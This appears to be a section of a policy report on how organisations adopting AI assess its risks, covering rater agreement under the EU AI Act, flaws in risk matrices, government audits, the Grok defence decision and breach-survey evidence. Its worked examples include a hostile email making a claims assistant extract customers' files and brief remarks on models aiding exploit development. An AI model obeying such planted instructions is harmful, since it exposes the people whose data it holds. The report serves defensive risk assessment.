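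A developer can reduce these mistakes by checking identities. OpenAI does this with Astra, which gives vetted security staff far more help with exploits than ordinary users get. An adopter's own checks can't protect the wider world in this way, because an attacker who fails them can go elsewhere. The adopter can only decide which of its own staff get the wider access and record how they use it.

Even if defenders gain more than attackers overall, some organisations may lose. A small hospital with no security team may take months to install a patch, while an attacker can use an exploit the same day. O'Keefe argued in another 2024 post that widespread access to defence-favouring technologies can still increase risk.

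Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. Models have since improved so much that this finding is no longer reliable, as Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights suggests.

Critics of the current restrictions mostly object that they are too tight or that governments are neglecting other measures. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes the limits on access to Mythos as excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* criticises the US government for prioritising restrictions on models over help for critical infrastructure operators, who need AI tools to defend themselves. Even if these objections are right, a developer still needs to find out what its model can do before release. Developers should therefore assess exploit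 development first, whereas adopters and email providers are better placed to assess phishing.

### Which actors the published guidance addresses

An adopter looking for advice will find measures for every party in this chain, often in the same list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has labelled each of the 2,206 measures in its database by who would carry it out, the stage of a system's life, and the risk it addresses. An insurer can use the first label to set aside measures that only a developer or a government could take.

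The labels are useful because the source documents have such different audiences. The EU's code of practice is for developers of general-purpose models, NIST's generative AI profile is for organisations that build or use AI, and the International AI Safety Report is mainly for policymakers. An earlier review, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), considered sorting measures by actor but found that other categories fit more of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative said at the time that each document uses its own jargon and that it can be hard to tell which framework suits a particular actor.

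For the current database, the researchers screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. They chose 47 documents, about half of them from 2025. A language model helped assign the labels, and the researchers checked its labels against those of human reviewers.

The database excludes documents about a single sector, a single type of AI system or a single risk. A workbook for banks or a scoring method for AI agents would not qualify, although many adopters rely on such documents. Comparing the number of measures for adopters and developers would therefore probably understate how much guidance adopters have. A bank that uses the database should also search for guidance specific to its sector.

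## How well do these assessments work?

An assessment is useful to an adopter only if different assessors would give similar ratings, staff carry it out, and doing so reduces harm. Researchers have run small experiments on whether assessors agree, mostly when applying the EU's AI Act. The evidence on whether assessments reduce harm is much weaker.

### Do different assessors reach the same rating?

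Staff at appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, had difficulty classifying business systems under drafts of the EU's AI Act. In *AI Act* (2023), they rated 18% of 106 systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. They couldn't classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear.

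appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) lists appliedAI as the classifier of all 106 systems, so these figures measure one organisation's uncertainty, not disagreement between assessors. Some of the doubt came from short descriptions that left out important details. In appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, reviewers could not classify 69 of 628 German start-ups (11%). The two studies used different samples and methods, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the final law is clearer.

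A better test is to give several people the same systems to classify. In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues did this in 2023 with 16 people, seven of whom had legal training. Each person first classified four AI systems without help under the draft Act, then four others using a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a category. Four of the systems were obvious cases, such as a spam filter. The other four were cases that earlier researchers had found difficult, such as social robots for children with autism.

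The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

**α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, ratings with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to use.

| Participants | Obvious cases, unaided | Obvious cases, with tree | Hard cases, unaided | Hard cases, with tree |
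|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal training | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| No legal training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Every figure is well below 0.67. The tree increased agreement on obvious cases among people without legal training, but reduced it among the lawyers, and among everyone on the hard cases. It also raised accuracy on the obvious cases from 65.6% to 71.9%, but that is only two more correct answers out of 32 (23 instead of 21).

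Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. In November 2026, they asked five AI ethics experts to classify two systems. All five rated one of them, a tool that ranks job applicants, as high-risk. The other system outlines body parts on medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three experts rated it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had chosen this system partly because its classification was debatable, and none of the experts was a lawyer.

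#### Judgements of harm and checks of evidence

Assessors may disagree even more when they judge how likely or severe a harm is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of mental-health AI. Their agreement (alpha) was −0.014 for the likelihood of harm and −0.001 for its severity, no better than chance. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes, mainly because they had different views on what AI should do in mental health care. Clearer instructions would not settle such a disagreement, so an organisation would first have to decide which view to adopt.

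Assessors agreed more when they checked for concrete evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. Most disagreements arose when a document described a control but the assessors had nothing to inspect. An adopter can therefore expect more consistent ratings if it asks for a log or a settings page instead of a description.

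The paper argues that one-level differences should have little effect on its final results, which combine many scores. This is less true under the highest-level rule, where one factor can decide the tier.

#### A high agreement rate can mislead

Two reviewers who each rate a random 95% of proposals low-risk and the rest high-risk will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). An organisation whose reviewers agree 90% of the time should therefore check how often they agree about the few proposals that at least one of them rated high-risk.

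Software's ratings can also look more accurate than they are. The appliedAI Institute's researchers had five language models vote on each start-up's products, and two people then reviewed the results. The models' rating matched the final one for 501 of 559 start-ups, or 89.6%. They wrongly rated 49 low-risk start-ups as high-risk but missed none of the 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk. But the reviewers had seen the models' answers first, and people rating the start-ups from scratch might have agreed with the models less often.

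#### Misuse and intended use

Assessors can also disagree because they picture different uses of the same system. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of one large company who used an online tool to classify their own AI systems under the Act. Some considered hypothetical misuse when answering a question about prohibited practices that concerned the intended use, and they often chose the wrong category as a result. This is another reason to score intended use and misuse separately.

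Of the 67 employees who worked unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. Each employee rated a different system, so the study can't show whether two employees would have given the same system the same rating.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of FS-ISAC's workbook, California's form or the ARC method for agents. An adopter can run its own by asking two people to rate the same 20 past proposals separately and comparing their ratings. If the ratings differ, the form may be unclear, or the supplier may have left out something important.

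### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Assessors who agree on every rating can still put risks in the wrong order. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that combines a rating for probability with one for severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such tables can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. For example, suppose the insurer uses this matrix:

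| Chance in a year | Loss under $100,000 | Loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Loss over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Moderate | High | High |
| 10% to 50% | Low | Moderate | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Moderate |

It then rates two misuse scenarios for its claims assistant.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets a large false claim paid | 11% | $110,000 | Moderate | $12,100 |
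| A hostile email extracts customers' files | 9% | $900,000 | Low | $81,000 |

The insurer would deal with the false claim first, although the expected loss from the hostile email is nearly seven times as large. This is because the false claim is just above a boundary for both probability and loss, while the email is just below a boundary for both. The matrix also treats losses of $110,000 and $900,000 alike, a problem Cox called "range compression".

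The errors can be worse when severe events are rarer than minor ones. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's finding that ranking risks at random can then be better than using the matrix. A simpler matrix shows how this can happen. It rates a risk as high if its probability is over 50% and its loss is over $500,000, low if neither is true, and moderate if only one is.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
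|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty refund fraud | 70% | $50,000 | Moderate | $35,000 |
| Theft of some customers' files | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| Theft of all customers' files | 5% | $700,000 | Moderate | $35,000 |

The scenario with the lowest rating has four times the expected loss of either of the others. Using the matrix to pick the larger risk between it and one of the others is worse than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time, because the matrix rating is wrong every time. Misuse often follows this pattern, since minor abuse is common and disasters are rare.

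Cox's argument does not apply to every method in this report. FIPS 199, for example, rates only severity. An organisation may also have good reason to give more weight to a rare loss that could bankrupt it than the expected loss suggests. But an adopter that has rough figures for probability and loss should multiply them before it converts them into colours or words. An adopter without figures can still use a matrix to start a discussion, but shouldn't use it to divide a budget.

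### Do organisations carry out the assessments?

An organisation can't assess systems it doesn't know it has. The GAO found that the US Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, although requirements to do so had been in development since 2020. Officials couldn't explain the delay because they lacked records and the staff responsible had changed.

Agencies may also lack people who can judge a supplier's answers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. Officials told the auditors they had limited access to data scientists and other experts who could evaluate suppliers' proposals and test AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov. The auditors also found that agencies were not systematically collecting or sharing lessons from past purchases. Without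 experts or shared lessons, an agency could complete every form and still miss a supplier's incorrect claim.

These audits cover inventories and purchasing, not how many high-impact systems have the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires or how thorough those assessments are. Outsiders can check more in Canada, where departments publish their results, but a published questionnaire doesn't show whether the department's answers were right.

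### Grok and the US Department of Defense

An organisation may adopt a model even when officials have identified a problem with it. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense agreed to let xAI's chatbot, Grok, be used on classified systems. In the preceding months, officials at several federal agencies had raised concerns about the safety and reliability of xAI's tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GigaLaw's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*.

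The National Security Agency and the General Services Administration were among them, according to the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator (2026). Warren wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask how the department would reduce the risks. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had turned up on Google the year before. She also asked for a copy of the agreement (Bloomberg Government, *xAI's Grok Poses Serious Risks to Military, Warren Tells Hegseth*, 2026).

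The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Warren is a political opponent of the administration. The department may also have assessed the risk itself in secret and found it acceptable. The case therefore doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, or that anyone ignored a required assessment.

Contract terms, as well as safety, may have mattered. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, xAI had agreed to let the military use its models in all lawful scenarios. At the same time, employees of Google and OpenAI were petitioning their companies to keep the limits Anthropic had set.

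Several agencies reportedly gave warnings, but the Department of Defense made the decision. An adopter can avoid this weakness by writing down who can stop a purchase and requiring anyone who overrules a warning to sign a record of their reasons.

### Do assessments reduce harm?

Surveys of breaches are the closest thing to evidence on this question. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* of July 2025, based on research by the Ponemon Institute, covers 600 organisations that had data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper controls on access to AI. One in five of the 600 reported a breach involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average than those with little or none.

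The 97% figure is not strong evidence that access controls work, because it describes only about 78 organisations and the report has no matching figure for organisations that had no breach. If 97% of those also lacked controls, the figure would not show whether controls help. The 13% figure also doesn't show how common AI breaches are in general, because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind.

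Even a survey that included organisations without breaches could mislead. Suppose that, of 1,000 organisations, 500 have well-funded security teams and 500 have poorly funded ones. Each organisation in the first group has a 2% chance of a breach and each in the second has a 10% chance, whether or not it uses an assessment form. But 80% of the first group use the form, compared with 20% of the second.

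| Breaches | Organisations with the form | Organisations without it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded security | 8 of 400 | 2 of 100 |
| Poorly funded security | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| Total | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) |

The form has no effect in this example, yet organisations without it have more than twice as many breaches. A survey could also make the form look harmful if organisations introduced it because they had just had a breach.

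No randomised study of an adopter framework appears to exist, so nobody knows how much harm these frameworks prevent, if any. To find out, researchers could choose at random which organisations start using a framework first, then compare how many in each group had breaches. Because breaches are rare, the study would need about 1,100 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly breach rate from 4% to 2%.

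Individual safeguards are easier to test than whole assessments. An adopter can measure how often hostile emails succeed against an assistant before and after restricting its access to files. It can also count how many assessments lead to such a change. If 100 assessments in a row change nothing, they probably aren't reducing harm.

### Is an assessment worth its cost?

An assessment can be useful even without proof that it prevents breaches. It produces an inventory, which an organisation needs when it has to remove a product quickly. For example, a US agency that didn't know which of its software used DeepSeek could not fully comply with the order to remove it. An assessment also names someone responsible for the system, so that questions don't go unanswered after staff leave. If the organisation has written down its limits in advance, a manager who wants to stop a project can cite an agreed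 rule instead of a personal opinion.

An assessment can have these benefits even if its risk rating is imprecise. Two assessors might disagree about whether the insurer's assistant is a moderate or a high risk, but both would record which files it can open, and either could notice that it doesn't need access to all of them.

The costs are also hard to measure. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year to comply with the AI Act for one product. That estimate predates the final law and mainly concerns companies that build high-risk systems, so an adopter's costs could be much lower. Hanif and colleagues' participants took less than two minutes per system on average for the initial sorting, though they had only a short description to read. Most of the expense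 comes later, from tests, legal advice and negotiations with suppliers.

Fear of a high rating may also discourage useful projects. In 2023, appliedAI reported hearing from suppliers that companies were very reluctant to use AI that might count as high-risk. However, its non-profit subsidiary, the appliedAI Institute, later found that high-risk start-ups had raised an average of €7.16 million, compared with €5.66 million for low-risk ones. The funding data are from July 2024, before the Act took effect, so investors may not yet have considered the costs.

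A slow assessment can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and some had put sensitive company information into free public tools. People may under-report this behaviour, and the survey doesn't show that slow approvals caused it. Strict policies also create more rules to break, so a high rate of violations doesn't always mean more danger.

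Slow reviews could plausibly push staff towards unapproved tools. Suppose an insurer takes three months to approve a tool that summarises documents, and 30 of its 200 claims handlers use personal accounts on a public app in the meantime. Customers' medical letters would then go to an app the insurer can't monitor while it reviews a safer one. The insurer could reduce this risk by giving staff an approved tool for simple tasks from the start and setting a deadline for decisions on low-risk uses. This would leave reviewers more time to assess agents that can open files and send email.
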